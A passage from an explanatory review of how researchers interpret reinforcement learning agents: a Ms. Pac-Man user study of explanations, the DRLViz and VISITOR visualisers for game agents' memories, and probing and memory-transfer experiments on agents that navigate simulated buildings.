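| Next action in words | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Overall, people were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38% of those answers were correct. Confidence was somewhat informative with the video, since accuracy fell to 46% when people were less confident. With the sentence, people were slightly less accurate when they were confident than when they weren't.

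The understanding ratings were even less useful. People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although they identified nearly twice as many goals with the video. They rated the reward charts lowest, but their answers with the charts were the second most accurate. The 32 people who reported understanding little or nothing from the charts got 42% of their answers right, compared with 32% for the 40 who reported understanding most or all of them. These groups are small, so the reversal may be due to chance, but there is no sign that higher ratings went with better answers.

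A likely reason is that people find a short, clear sentence easy to understand and mistake that for understanding the agent. They also never found out whether their answers were right, so they could not correct this mistake. Their accuracy was about the same on the last question as on the first.

Across individuals, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was only 0.159. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between explanations because each person answered just 16 questions. Luck therefore had a large effect on individual scores and would have hidden part of any real relationship.

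If participants had only been asked whether each explanation helped, their ratings would have ranked the sentence just behind the video and put the reward charts last. This supports Gyevnar and Towers's argument that such ratings measure people's opinions and not whether they can use an explanation. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants rated two kinds of causal diagram 4.50 and 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand what the agents were doing. These ratings suggest that participants liked the diagrams, but establishing that they understood the agents requires a question with a known answer.

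Ratings can still help identify presentation problems. The low ratings for the reward charts, together with the comments, suggest that the charts need a better introduction or a different audience.

### Whether looking ahead made the difference

The video and the reward charts, which concern the agent's future, scored higher than the sentence and the saliency map, which concern one decision. This difference alone doesn't prove that people need to see the future to identify a goal.

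The reward charts are weak support for this. Without the "lose a life" questions, people were right 29.8% of the time with the charts and 29.7% with the sentence. The charts' advantage came entirely from that goal, the only one with negative rewards, and it depended on how the researchers had written the reward. If they had trained the agent to lose a life by giving it +1 when a ghost caught it, all the bars would have pointed up and people would have lost their main clue.

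The video differs from the sentence in more than its time span. It shows movement, includes many frames and actions, and requires no technical knowledge to follow. It is also the only one of the four that isn't really a snapshot. People watched the agent play, so their 53.0% mostly measures how well they can infer a goal from behaviour.

To separate these causes, researchers could keep the agents and frames the same and randomly assign people to text or video covering the next 1, 10 or 40 steps. If accuracy rose with the number of steps in both formats, the time span or the amount of information would be responsible. If video did better at every length, the format would matter too. Another group could see 40 frames from unrelated moments, each with the agent's action. This group would see as many frames and actions as people who watched 40 consecutive steps, so any advantage of the continuous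 video would have to come from seeing how one step leads to the next.

An earlier Pac-Man test came closer to keeping the format constant. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people named which of two objectives an agent had from either of two types of explanation. Both types used colours to mark parts of the game.

The low scores could also be due more to the participants than to the explanations. Towers and colleagues included no attention checks in the survey, and most people spent only three to six minutes on the 16 questions. Those who took longer tended to score higher (correlation 0.325). The researchers call this correlation weak, but with 100 people it would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand experiments, so haste probably caused some of the wrong answers.

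Lack of expertise is harder to assess. The 39 participants with some experience of AI were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the others, but experience of AI doesn't imply knowledge of reinforcement learning. Researchers could give the same questions to specialists. They could also train a simple classifier to name the goal from the 40 expected rewards or from the saliency map. If the classifier succeeded where people failed, that would show that the explanations contain enough information to identify the goal but present it poorly.

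Reward charts also suit Ms. Pac-Man because an agent can collect a reward every few steps. An agent that has to cross a building may earn a reward only when it reaches its target. The next 40 expected rewards would then be close to zero for most of the journey, whatever the target was. Towers acknowledges that the method is less useful when rewards are rare.

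## The memory of an agent that collects items in a 3D game

Unlike a Ms. Pac-Man agent, which sees the whole maze on one screen, an agent with a first-person view sees only what is in front of it. A snapshot that explains its next turn therefore also has to include its memory, which is a long list of unlabelled numbers. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) describes a program of the same name that draws this memory as a picture, so that researchers can look for patterns in it.

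### Four items in a fixed order

The agent plays in ViZDoom, a research version of the 1990s game Doom. Its task is one of a set of exploration and reasoning problems designed to run without a supercomputer (Beeching, Wolf and colleagues, 2019, *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget*). The agent has to collect green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue "soul-sphere", in that order. Taking an item out of order kills it. The walls, the items and the agent start in random places each time, so it can't memorise a route. It has at most 525 steps. The agent gains 0.5 points for each correct item, and loses 0.25 for a wrong one and 0.0001 for each step.

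Convolutional layers turn each frame into a list of features. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of memory layer, then combines these features with the previous hidden state to produce a new hidden state. This has 128 numbers, or elements, each between −1 and 1. For each element, the GRU calculates a proposed value and a gate *z* between 0 and 1, and mixes the old and proposed values:

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × proposed value

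Suppose an element is at 0.8 and the proposed value is −0.6. With a gate of 0.05, the new value is 0.73, so the element changes little. With a gate of 0.9, it is −0.46. An element whose gate stays very close to 0 can hold its value for hundreds of steps.

The network calculates the probabilities of five movements from the hidden state alone, and the trained agent takes the most probable one. The current frame therefore affects the action only through the hidden state, so an element of that state that responds to an item may reflect the current frame rather than a memory of earlier ones.

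### Drawing and sorting the memory

Jaunet and colleagues recorded the trained agent in 20 episodes. For each episode, DRLViz draws a grid with one column per time step and one row per memory element. The grid can contain 67,200 cells. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange, and values near 0 are grey. When an analyst moves a slider to a time step, the program shows the frame, the action probabilities and the agent's position on a map. Timelines below the grid show when an item was in view or when the agent collected one, and the analyst can drag them over the grid to see which rows change at the same moments.

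One timeline shows how undecided the agent is, calculated as 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities. Even a completely certain agent scores 0.84, because the variance of five probabilities can't exceed 0.16. A single value is therefore easy to misread, since the scale supposedly runs from 0 for "sure" to 1 for "unsure", but the timeline is still useful for comparing moments.

The rows start in no meaningful order, so the program offers several ways to sort them. "Activation" sorts elements by the total size of their values, and "change" sorts them by the total size of their step-to-step changes. "Stable" reverses the "change" order. "Similar", despite its name, finds elements whose average during a chosen interval differs from their average over the episode.

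Suppose the agent collects a health pack at step 4 of a six-step episode, and the analyst selects steps 4 to 6:

| Element | Values at steps 1–6 | Activation | Change | Similar |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0, 0, 0, −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Only element A could be a record of the health pack, and only the "similar" ordering ranks it first. The "activation" ordering ranks B first, and the "change" ordering ranks C first.

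Jaunet and colleagues describe the elements with the highest activation as those "most involved in decisions", because modern training methods make large values unlikely in unused elements. But B adds the same amount to each action's score at every step, so it can't explain why the agent turns left at one moment and right at another. An element with small values can also have a large effect if the next layer gives it large weights. Gradients would measure this effect more directly. Jaunet and colleagues considered displaying them too, but had not found a way that kept the program usable.

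### One element, interpreted three times

Three experienced reinforcement learning researchers tried the program. After a ten-minute demonstration, each spent 35 minutes exploring the recorded episodes and explaining their thoughts aloud.

Expert 3 in Jaunet and colleagues' study started with a t-SNE plot, which places similar hidden states close together. He selected a cluster and found that it ran continuously from the start of the episode until the green armour came into view. He interpreted this as one of the agent's objectives, finding the first item. Each hidden state is calculated from the previous one, so neighbouring steps tend to cluster anyway. The timing of the cluster's end, when the green armour appeared, supports his interpretation better than its continuity does.

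He then sorted the rows by "stable" and noticed an element that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange for the rest of the episode. He first thought it recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour.

In another episode, the same element was grey at the start. He replayed both episodes and saw that the agent had started with the red armour in view in the first, but with no armour in view in the second. In a third episode, the green armour was in view from the start and the element was orange throughout. He now concluded that the element recorded whether the agent had seen any armour. But the element stayed orange even after the agent collected the green armour, with the red armour still in view, so he added that it also recorded this collection.

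A simpler rule fits all these observations. The element is grey if the agent has seen no armour, blue if it has seen only the red armour, and orange once it has seen the green armour. Collecting the green armour needs no separate explanation, because the agent always sees it before collecting it.

Jaunet and colleagues recorded which items were in view at every step, so they could have tested each version of the rule on the remaining episodes by predicting the element's colour and counting the errors. They present the experts' findings as hypotheses for this kind of testing outside the program.

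### Explaining a wrong turn and a death

Expert 1 noticed in the chart of action probabilities that the agent had turned right for almost 15 steps in a row. The replay showed it turning round in a dead end. Later in the episode it returned to the same dead end and turned round again. The expert concluded that the agent had gone back while searching because its memory did not contain the dead end.

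This is a plausible explanation of the wrong turn, but the return alone can't establish it. The memory might contain the dead end in a form that is hard to see in the grid, or the agent might not use that information when choosing a direction.

*DRLViz* includes a more detailed example from an easier task, in which a different agent with 512 memory elements has to collect health packs and avoid poison vials. An analyst looked through all the episodes and found two in which the agent died from taking vials. In the one she examined, the agent had enough room to avoid the vials and had apparently detected them, since the saliency map highlighted them.

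She selected the period in which the agent took its last three vials and sorted the rows by "similar". The top element was light orange for most of the episode. It turned blue when the agent took a vial, then faded through grey back to orange. Since the agent can't see its own health, she interpreted this element as the agent's learned estimate of it.

The second-to-last vial did not turn the element blue, although the agent's health was below 20 out of 100. In the replay, the agent tried to dodge this vial but hit it after the vial had left its field of view. She suggested that the memory had therefore not registered the damage. Twenty steps later, the agent took another vial along with a health pack, and died. Perhaps it took the risk because it overestimated its health.

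The story accounts for every step, but an element that doesn't track health could produce the same steps if it responded to a vial at close range and then faded. Such an element would also not respond to a vial outside the field of view. If the element does track health, it should respond to health packs too, and its values should follow the health the game records. A researcher could also return to the moment before the last vial, set the element to its blue value and let the agent continue. If the agent then avoided the vial, that would be good evidence that the element affects such decisions. Jaunet and colleagues did not report such a rerun.

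### Whether the agent deals with one item at a time

Expert 1 also examined the last part of an episode, between the health pack and the soul-sphere. He found two elements that were blue during this period and grey for most of the rest of the episode. He called them "flags" and thought they recorded that the agent had the health pack and should now look for the soul-sphere.

However, both elements turned blue four steps before the agent reached the health pack. A record of collecting the pack should not appear before the agent collects it, so the elements may instead respond to being close to the pack. A researcher could test this by removing the pack just before the agent touches it and checking whether the elements stay blue.

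The match could also be a coincidence, because an analyst has 128 elements to compare with each event. If every element switched once, at a random step in a 525-step episode, each would have a 9 in 525 chance of switching within four steps of the event. About two of the 128 would match the event by chance, but on average only 0.04 would match it again in a second episode. Real elements don't switch at random, but the calculation shows why Expert 3 was right to look at several episodes.

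In one episode, Expert 2 noticed that the agent came across the soul-sphere before collecting the first three items. The saliency map did not mark the sphere, and the memory did not visibly change. When the agent saw it again after collecting those items, the map marked it and the memory changed. Expert 2 first thought that the agent had failed to perceive the sphere, then concluded that it had ignored it on purpose. However, the two views may have differed in distance or angle. A fairer test would give the network the same frame twice, once with the hidden state from before the agent collected the third item and once with the hidden state from after.

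Together, the experts concluded that the agent deals with one item at a time and stores only which items it has collected, not the positions of all the items it has seen. The evidence does not establish the claim about positions. Expert 2 found an element that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until it had collected both the red armour and the pack, which suggests that the agent retains something about items it will need later. Positions could also be stored across many elements without any single row visibly switching. This is one reason researchers use probes to look for maps and positions in the memories of agents that navigate houses.

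Researchers could run the agent in pairs of otherwise identical mazes to help settle whether it stores item positions. The soul-sphere would be visible from the start in one maze and hidden until the agent has the first three items in the other. If the agent stores no positions, seeing the sphere early should not help it reach it sooner.

Expert 1 was not an independent judge, because he had designed the agent and its task and was the main collaborator in designing DRLViz. Jaunet reports in *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that early reviewers considered the expert study a weak point. He also states that none of the three experts had taken part in the design, which contradicts the original account.

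### Running an agent with part of its memory set to zero

Jaunet and colleagues did rerun an agent with a reduced memory, but it was the one that collected health packs. They kept the half of its 512 memory elements with the highest activation and set the rest to 0. The table shows averages over 100 episodes.

| Memory | Steps survived | Health packs taken | Poison vials taken | Health |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
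| All 512 elements | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| Most active 256 | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |

They suggested that at least 256 elements are not essential. This seems reasonable for average performance on an easy task, but they didn't test what any particular element represents or try removing a random half. If removing a random half had made as little difference, the result wouldn't support sorting by activation.

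*What if we Reduce the Memory of an Artificial Doom Player?* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) applies the idea to the task with four ordered items, in an interactive web page where readers can remove memory elements themselves. According to Jaunet, the best reduction kept the quarter of the elements that changed most, plus some chosen by hand because their patterns seemed related to the last item. The agent had had trouble reaching that item with other reductions.

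This is the closest they came to testing an interpretation. If those elements help the agent reach the last item, restoring them should improve its play, and apparently it did. But Jaunet reports no scores and no comparison with restoring the same number of other elements.

Setting an element to 0 is also different from deleting it. Expert 3's element was grey, or close to 0, when the agent had seen no armour, so keeping it at 0 could make the agent act as if it had seen none. Replacing the element's value with one from a different situation would be more informative. For example, after the agent has seen the green armour, a researcher could change the element from orange to blue and see whether the agent starts looking for the green armour again.

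### What a single column of memory leaves out

The agent uses only one column at a time, because its current hidden state contains everything it can use about the past. A researcher also needs the earlier columns to work out what the numbers mean.

In the six-step example, 0.9 is a normal value for element B, while −0.8 in element A marks an event. You can't tell either from one column, because you need to know each element's values at other times. Even 0 may be meaningful, as it seems to be in the armour element.

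Other facts may depend on several elements together. The armour element is orange both before and after the agent collects the green armour, yet the agent has to distinguish these situations, because taking the red armour too early is fatal. If it does so from memory, the information must involve other elements. Suppose element *x* is greater than element *y* exactly when the agent has collected the green armour. If *x* is 0.2, the agent has the armour when *y* is −0.2 but not when *y* is 0.6. An analyst who looks at each row separately could easily miss this relationship, but a linear probe could find it.

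Even a recording of the whole sequence doesn't show why Expert 1's two elements changed together. Both might be responding to the nearby health pack, or one might be driving the other. The fixed order of items makes this harder to work out, because "has the health pack" and "needs the soul-sphere" become true at the same moment in every successful episode. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to change one element at a time and observe the effect on the other element and on the agent's route.

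### Comparing whole episodes in VISITOR

DRLViz shows every memory element, which limits how large a memory it can handle. Beyond about 1,200 steps and 1,000 elements, each cell is smaller than a pixel. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *VISITOR*, partly because the experts they interviewed expected little benefit from examining individual activations.

VISITOR draws each moment of an episode as a point on a two-dimensional map, placing similar game states close together and joining successive moments with lines. Another view merges similar states and bundles the lines to show more clearly where episodes diverge. The program can also show a map of the network's activations beside the map of game states. If an analyst selects a group of similar frames and their activations are far apart, the network may be processing the frames differently.

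For example, the Doom agent might face the same wall before and after collecting the green armour. The two frames would be in the same place on the map of game states, but their hidden states could be far apart. DRLViz could help identify which elements of the hidden state had changed, which a single point on VISITOR's map can't show.

Metz and colleagues tested VISITOR with eight experts in two rounds, using agents that played Breakout, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. All eight identified key events in Breakout, such as the ball breaking through the wall. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for oxygen, four of the five who did the task noticed that better-trained agents had learned to refill. Only two noticed that the agent also had to collect divers before it could refill.

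These results provide little evidence about the value of the activation map. In the first round, the experts relied mainly on a chart of rewards and images of the game, and often found the two-dimensional maps hard to interpret. Metz and colleagues added the activation map and the view of diverging episodes afterwards, and only four experts tried the new version, two of whom had already used the old one.

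Six of the eight did propose a useful change to the Breakout agent. The agent chose actions at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes narrowly missed the ball. The six suggested always taking the most probable action, which Metz and colleagues confirm prevents some of the misses. This changes how the agent selects an action from its probabilities but does not alter its activations.

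In Ms. Pac-Man, one expert thought an agent was getting stuck in a corner because no reward was close enough. The study doesn't report a test of this explanation, but it would be easy to put a dot near the corner and see whether the agent leaves.

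## What can be read from the memory of agents that navigate houses

The experts who studied the Doom agent thought its memory did not record where items were, but they examined it one row at a time. Probes can search all the rows together. Researchers have used them on agents that move through simulated homes, partly to find out whether the memory holds a map, meaning a record of the surroundings good enough for finding shortcuts.

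### Facts sought in the memory of sighted agents

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) trained agents with cameras in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. Some agents had to get within 1 metre of a named object, such as a bowl, with the object in view. Others had to reach a given point, and a sensor gave them the distance and direction to that point at every step. In both kinds of agent, a GRU with 512 units combined the processed image with the goal and its own previous state, and the agent's action depended on these units.

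Dwivedi and colleagues trained two versions of the agent for each task. One had fixed image layers already trained on photographs, and the other had a smaller image network that learned along with the agent. The table shows their results in rooms they had not trained in. SPL, or "success weighted by path length", divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the agent's path and counts failures as 0. An agent that reaches its goal in 16 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 62.5% for that run.

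| Task and image layers | Success | SPL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find an object, pre-trained | 45.8% | 23.0% |
| Find an object, small network | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Reach a point, pre-trained | 92.5% | 75.5% |
| Reach a point, small network | 87.8% | 71.2% |

The simulator keeps an exact record of each scene, which supplied the labels for the probes. Dwivedi and colleagues looked for these facts:

- **The target:** its distance and direction and, for objects, whether it was visible and how much of the image it filled.
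- **The surroundings:** whether the agent could reach each of 36 points, arranged in three circles around it.
- **The journey so far:** the agent's distance and direction from its starting point, whether it had been in the same place before, and whether it had just hit something.

Capable agents seldom hit things or return to the same place, so their own routes would have given few examples of either. The researchers therefore had a person steer through the rooms, deliberately hitting things and revisiting places, and fed the same 101 routes to every network. This makes the networks easy to compare, but the probes read memories from routes that the agents did not choose and might never have taken.

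The probes were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. These probes are flexible enough to compute some facts themselves, so the researchers also trained probes on untrained networks with the same design.

Among the object-finding agents, the one with pre-trained image layers gave the best results. The probe used this agent's memory to predict whether it could reach the nearest point straight ahead, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth. Given one reachable and one blocked point, the probe would rank the reachable one higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also read the target's visibility and the record of visited places better from this agent than from the other networks. However, it read the distance from the starting point only slightly better than from untrained networks, and it read collisions poorly from every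 network.

Predictions were better for points in front of this agent than for points behind it. A map would cover both, so the memory may mostly reflect what the camera currently shows.

For the point-reaching agents, the probes predicted reachable points well in every direction, even when the networks were untrained. Dwivedi and colleagues then removed one input at a time. When they replaced the position sensor's readings with noise, points in front of the agent were easier to predict than points behind it. With a blank image, points behind were easier, possibly because a change in the distance to the target means the agent has just moved and can return to the spot it left. The good predictions in every direction could therefore come from the current image and the last step rather than from a map.

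### Which units matter to the probe and which to the agent

Dwivedi and colleagues used Shapley values to find the units that contribute to each prediction, and ReShap also used them to measure the contributions of features. Suppose a probe estimates the probability that the target is visible. Without information from any unit, its estimate is 0.30. Unit A alone raises this to 0.50, unit B alone raises it to 0.40, and both together raise it to 0.80. Unit A therefore adds 0.20 if it is included before unit B and 0.40 if it is included after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The same calculation gives unit B a value of 0.20. The two values add up to the total increase of 0.50.

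Dwivedi and colleagues ranked the units for each fact by the average size of these values over all recorded moments. In the object-finding agent, unit 10 was among the most important for target visibility and tended to be high when the target was in view. Unit 402 tended to be high when something blocked the way ahead.

A unit's high rank shows that the probe relies on it, but the agent may not. The researchers therefore held groups of units at their average values while the agent navigated. This is safer than setting them to 0, which Jaunet and colleagues did with the Doom agents.

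In the object-finding agent, holding 10 of the target-visibility units constant reduced SPL much more than doing the same to 50 random units. Holding more of the target-visibility units constant also reduced the success rate. This is good evidence that the agent uses these units to find objects.

Holding the units for reachable points constant had a less clear effect. SPL fell somewhat but the success rate rose, which the researchers suggest could be because the agent explored more. If these units detect obstacles, the agent should also have hit more furniture, but the researchers reported success, SPL and episode length, not collisions. Hilton and colleagues' test in CoinRun was more specific because it counted each cause of failure separately.

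Ranking units by how much they matter for a prediction can be misleading, as the point-reaching agent shows. Holding constant the 50 units that mattered most for predicting its distance from the start reduced its success rate to almost zero. However, six of these units were also among the top 50 for the distance to the target, and holding only those six constant was enough to cause a drastic drop. The agent evidently needs the distance to the target, which its sensor provides at every step anyway, so the first result is not good evidence that it navigates by tracking how far it has come.

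The unit ranked highest for distance from the start hardly changed. Its variance was 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, a standard deviation of about 0.00007. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the probe may have combined it with units for target distance. A decision tree can also split the data at any threshold, however small the differences, so the probe could have used these changes directly. The layer that chooses the agent's actions multiplies each unit by a weight, so such small changes would have almost no effect on the layer's output unless the weight were very large.

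The list of facts was also incomplete. When the researchers held constant half of the units that had seemed irrelevant to every fact, the point-reaching agent's success rate fell from 87.9% to 57.8%. Those units must contribute something the researchers had not probed for.

Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that the object-finding agent stores visited places in order to avoid going back to them. Their probes support the claim that it stores these places, but they did not test whether it uses them to avoid going back. That would have required disabling the units for visited places and counting how often the agent returned to the same spots. Their removal tests for this agent covered only target visibility and reachable points.

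### An agent that navigates without a camera

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied blind agents as a deliberate contrast to sighted ones. The agents have no camera or other way to sense walls, so any map must come from their memory of movement. At each step, they receive the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start. They can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Their memory is an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU, and stores 3,072 numbers in total.

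The researchers trained the agents in 483 digital copies of real buildings, rewarding them for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 20 centimetres of it. They then tested the agents in 18 new buildings. The table compares the blind agent with two other navigators. The "Bug" algorithm heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can get past. In this version, an oracle tells it whether to go left or right. The agent with a depth camera comes from a different study and was trained in more buildings.

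| Navigator | Success | SPL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug with an oracle | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The blind agent spends most of its time near walls, even though its reward favours short paths. Wijmans and colleagues thought it followed walls because it had no other way to get round obstacles in an unknown building. To test this, they trained agents in a single building with fixed coordinates. Those agents learned the shortest paths and did not follow walls, but they never reached the goal in a new building. The agents' strategy therefore depended on whether training let them memorise the building.

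To follow a wall, the agent has to detect that it has hit one. It has no collision sensor, but it can compare its movement with the 25 centimetres it should have covered. A linear probe applied to the memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and with 96% accuracy when it used only ten of the 3,072 numbers. Dwivedi and colleagues' probes had detected collisions poorly in sighted agents, which can often see an obstacle before they reach it.

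The agent also depends on much older information. Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory by rebuilding it at each step from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agent almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, during which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The exact length is uncertain because the agent had not trained with a shortened memory. But agents trained with a 256-step limit, the longest the researchers' resources allowed, also did worse than those without a limit.

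### A floor plan decoded from memory

Wijmans and colleagues then trained a separate network, the decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory. The plan shows which places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path are free to walk on. They scored it by intersection over union, which divides the area that is free in both the plan and the building by the area that is free in at least one of them. If 100 squares are free and the decoder marks 80 as free, 50 of them correctly, the score is 50/130, or 38%.

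Floor plans reconstructed from the trained agent's memory scored 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for those reconstructed from the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same paths. Learning to navigate therefore made the memory much more useful for reconstructing floor plans.

But part of the floor plan comes from the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent could not have sensed a wall it had never touched, so the decoder must have learned from its training buildings that walls usually come in parallel pairs. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder needs this general knowledge as well as the agent's memory.

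A simple record of the agent's path might also be enough to produce such plans. Training the same decoder on the list of positions the agent had visited would test this, just as one can train a probe on the raw frame for comparison. If the decoder's plans were equally good, the 32.5% would show only that the memory preserves the path.

The memory preserves much of the path. Another decoder could locate the agent's position 100 steps earlier to within about 1 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it used the memory from an unrelated journey. It was less accurate for excursions, in which the agent went out and back in a rough loop. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours and keeps what matters for reaching the goal. One of the DRLViz experts gave a similar explanation for an agent that returned to the same dead end. A floor plan without dead ends could still be a good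 guide to one goal, even though it would describe the building poorly.

### Handing the memory to a second agent

In their main experiment, Wijmans and colleagues copy one agent's memory into another. After the first agent walks from the start to the goal, they place a second agent at the same start, with the first agent's final memory and the same goal. The second agent has the same design and learns from the same kind of reward, but it trains with these copied memories. Both agents are tested in buildings that neither has trained in, so any information about the layout that the second agent begins with must come from the first.

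The second agent's SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. It took more direct paths and rarely followed walls. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start.

The difference of 22 points overstates the value of the inherited memory. In two control experiments, second agents trained with either an empty memory or one from an untrained network. Both had an SPL of about 72%, which is 13 points lower than with the inherited memory but still nine points above the first agent. About three of those nine points arise because the researchers had to leave out the 5% of journeys in which the first agent never reached the goal. Without those failures, the first agent's SPL would be about 66%. The other six points can't come from the inherited memory either, because the control agents didn't have it, so the best estimate of its contribution is 13 points.

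This is still a large improvement, and it is stronger evidence than the floor plan. The decoder learned from correct plans, and its score doesn't measure whether the information in the memory is useful for navigation, since a plan that scores 32.5% might contain every important doorway or none of them. The second agent never saw a plan and had to turn the memory into movements, using a network like the first agent's. It could only benefit if the memory contained information that helped it choose a better route.

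It is less certain that this information amounts to a map. Of 216 journeys that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% included at least one excursion, with an average length of 8.2 metres. If the memory held only the first agent's route with the excursions removed, the second agent could follow that route in either direction and still save a lot of distance.

Wijmans and colleagues therefore checked whether the second agent also went through places the first had not visited. On journeys where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first one's path, and 0.55 metres on the way back. They interpret this as evidence that the memory contains predictions about unexplored space, for example that the agent can cut across a room instead of walking along two walls. But 0.32 metres is little more than one step, and any second agent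 would stray a little from the original path, so the distance needs to be compared with that of an agent given an empty memory.

A harder test would send the second agent to a different goal, such as a room the first agent had passed on its way. A trimmed route would be of little use once the second agent had to leave it, but a map would still help. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" in a limited sense. They note that their results don't meet one influential definition of a cognitive map, which requires an animal to reach a goal from any starting point.

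### Whether the first agent uses a map to choose a turn

The floor plan and the handover both depend on a second network that learned to read the first agent's memory. These results show that the memory contains useful information, but the first agent might never use it in this way. It could head for the goal, follow any wall it hit, and use its memory to track which way around the wall it had already tried. Details of the layout could remain in the memory without affecting any turn. Researchers studying an agent that plays Sokoban have measured such a gap between what a probe can read and what the agent uses.

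The timing of both tests is also a problem. They used the final memory, after the first agent had reached the goal and had no more turns to choose. That memory contained information that the agent did not yet have when it stood at a junction halfway through.

A researcher could test the first agent directly by stopping it at a junction and replacing its memory with one from a copy of the building where it had already explored the left-hand passage and found a dead end. The agent's position, heading and goal would stay the same. Suppose the agent normally turned left but turned right after the swap, while memories from other runs in the original building did not have this effect. Its stored information about the passage would then be influencing the turn.

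Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, came closer to this by letting an agent reuse the information its own network had stored. The agent moves through 10 × 10 mazes and sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it, as a grid instead of a camera image. Whenever it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact. Its paths become shorter over repeated attempts, and it reaches the goal in new mazes 96% of the time.

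Li and Liu also compared the agent's memory with pictures of its paths. They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for combinations of memory values that rise and fall together with combinations of pixels. The ten strongest pairs each had a correlation above 0.8. However, the pictures show only the agent's paths, not the walls. Since the memory helps determine where the agent goes, one would expect it to correlate with the paths even if it contained no map.

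Disturbing the memory dimensions most informative about the agent's paths made those paths twice as long and halved its success rate. The agent's navigation therefore depends on something in those dimensions. Comparing this with equally large disturbances in other dimensions would help show whether it is spatial information.

### Agents that can see

A camera makes a map less necessary, because an agent can look at a room again instead of remembering it. Wijmans and colleagues tried their methods on an agent with a depth camera, but they could not repeat the experiment in which a second agent receives the first agent's memory. The first agent already took nearly the shortest paths, so the second had little to improve.

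Wijmans and colleagues could decode floor plans from the agent's memory, with mixed results. Plans decoded from the trained agent's memory scored slightly lower than those from an untrained network's on intersection over union (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for free and blocked places (61.8% against 53.1%). The two measures can disagree because they score indiscriminate guesses differently. If 43% of the area were free and a decoder marked all of it as free, it would score 43% on intersection over union but only 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as guessing. The balanced accuracy is therefore some evidence that the trained agent's memory contains information about the layout, but the researchers consider the results inconclusive. They suggest that a sighted agent might store a sparser record, such as which places connect to each other,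 and rely on its camera for the details.

*Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues, 2019) examines how a sighted agent organises its internal representation. The agent, which Zhu and colleagues designed in 2017, receives an image of its current view and an image of the view it has to reach. It has no recurrent memory, and its weights hold what it has learned about the rooms. Each pair of images produces a list of activations just before the agent chooses an action.

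A decoder could recover the agent's position and camera direction from these activations. That alone doesn't imply a map, because a single picture of a familiar room is often enough to work out where the camera was. Muryy and colleagues therefore also compared the activations for different places and goals. In a map, neighbouring spots should have similar activations wherever the agent is going. In this agent, the goal and camera direction influenced how the activations were arranged more than position did. The same spot could have quite different activations depending on whether the agent was heading for the sofa or the door.

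This arrangement makes sense for an agent that only has to choose its next movement. If it is facing away from the goal, it probably has to turn round, and this is true in many places. A decoder can still pick out the agent's position, even though position plays a minor part in the representation.

Position can also be read from agents with a recurrent memory. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents that search for patches of food while avoiding predators. Linear probes could read an agent's position relative to the origin of its world, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, better than chance. The paper treats this as evidence of memory and planning. But an agent can move only so far in 50 steps, so its current position already gives some information about where it was and where it will be. Comparing these probes with ones given only the current position would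 show how much the memory adds.

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (2025), Janny, Poirier and colleagues analysed how a sighted agent's memory holds the structure of the scene and information gathered during exploration. They found evidence in the memory of somewhat precise plans, but only for a limited distance ahead. A short plan doesn't require a map of the building, since the agent might form it from what it can see or has just passed.

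The blind agent needed hundreds of steps of memory to perform at its best. To find out how much a sighted agent relies on older information, a researcher could set its memory to zero every few seconds while it navigates. If it still reached its goals, it would not need a map built up over the whole journey. If it failed more often, the test would show that it uses its memory, but not which lost information caused the failures. It might have lost part of a map, or just its estimate of how fast it was moving.

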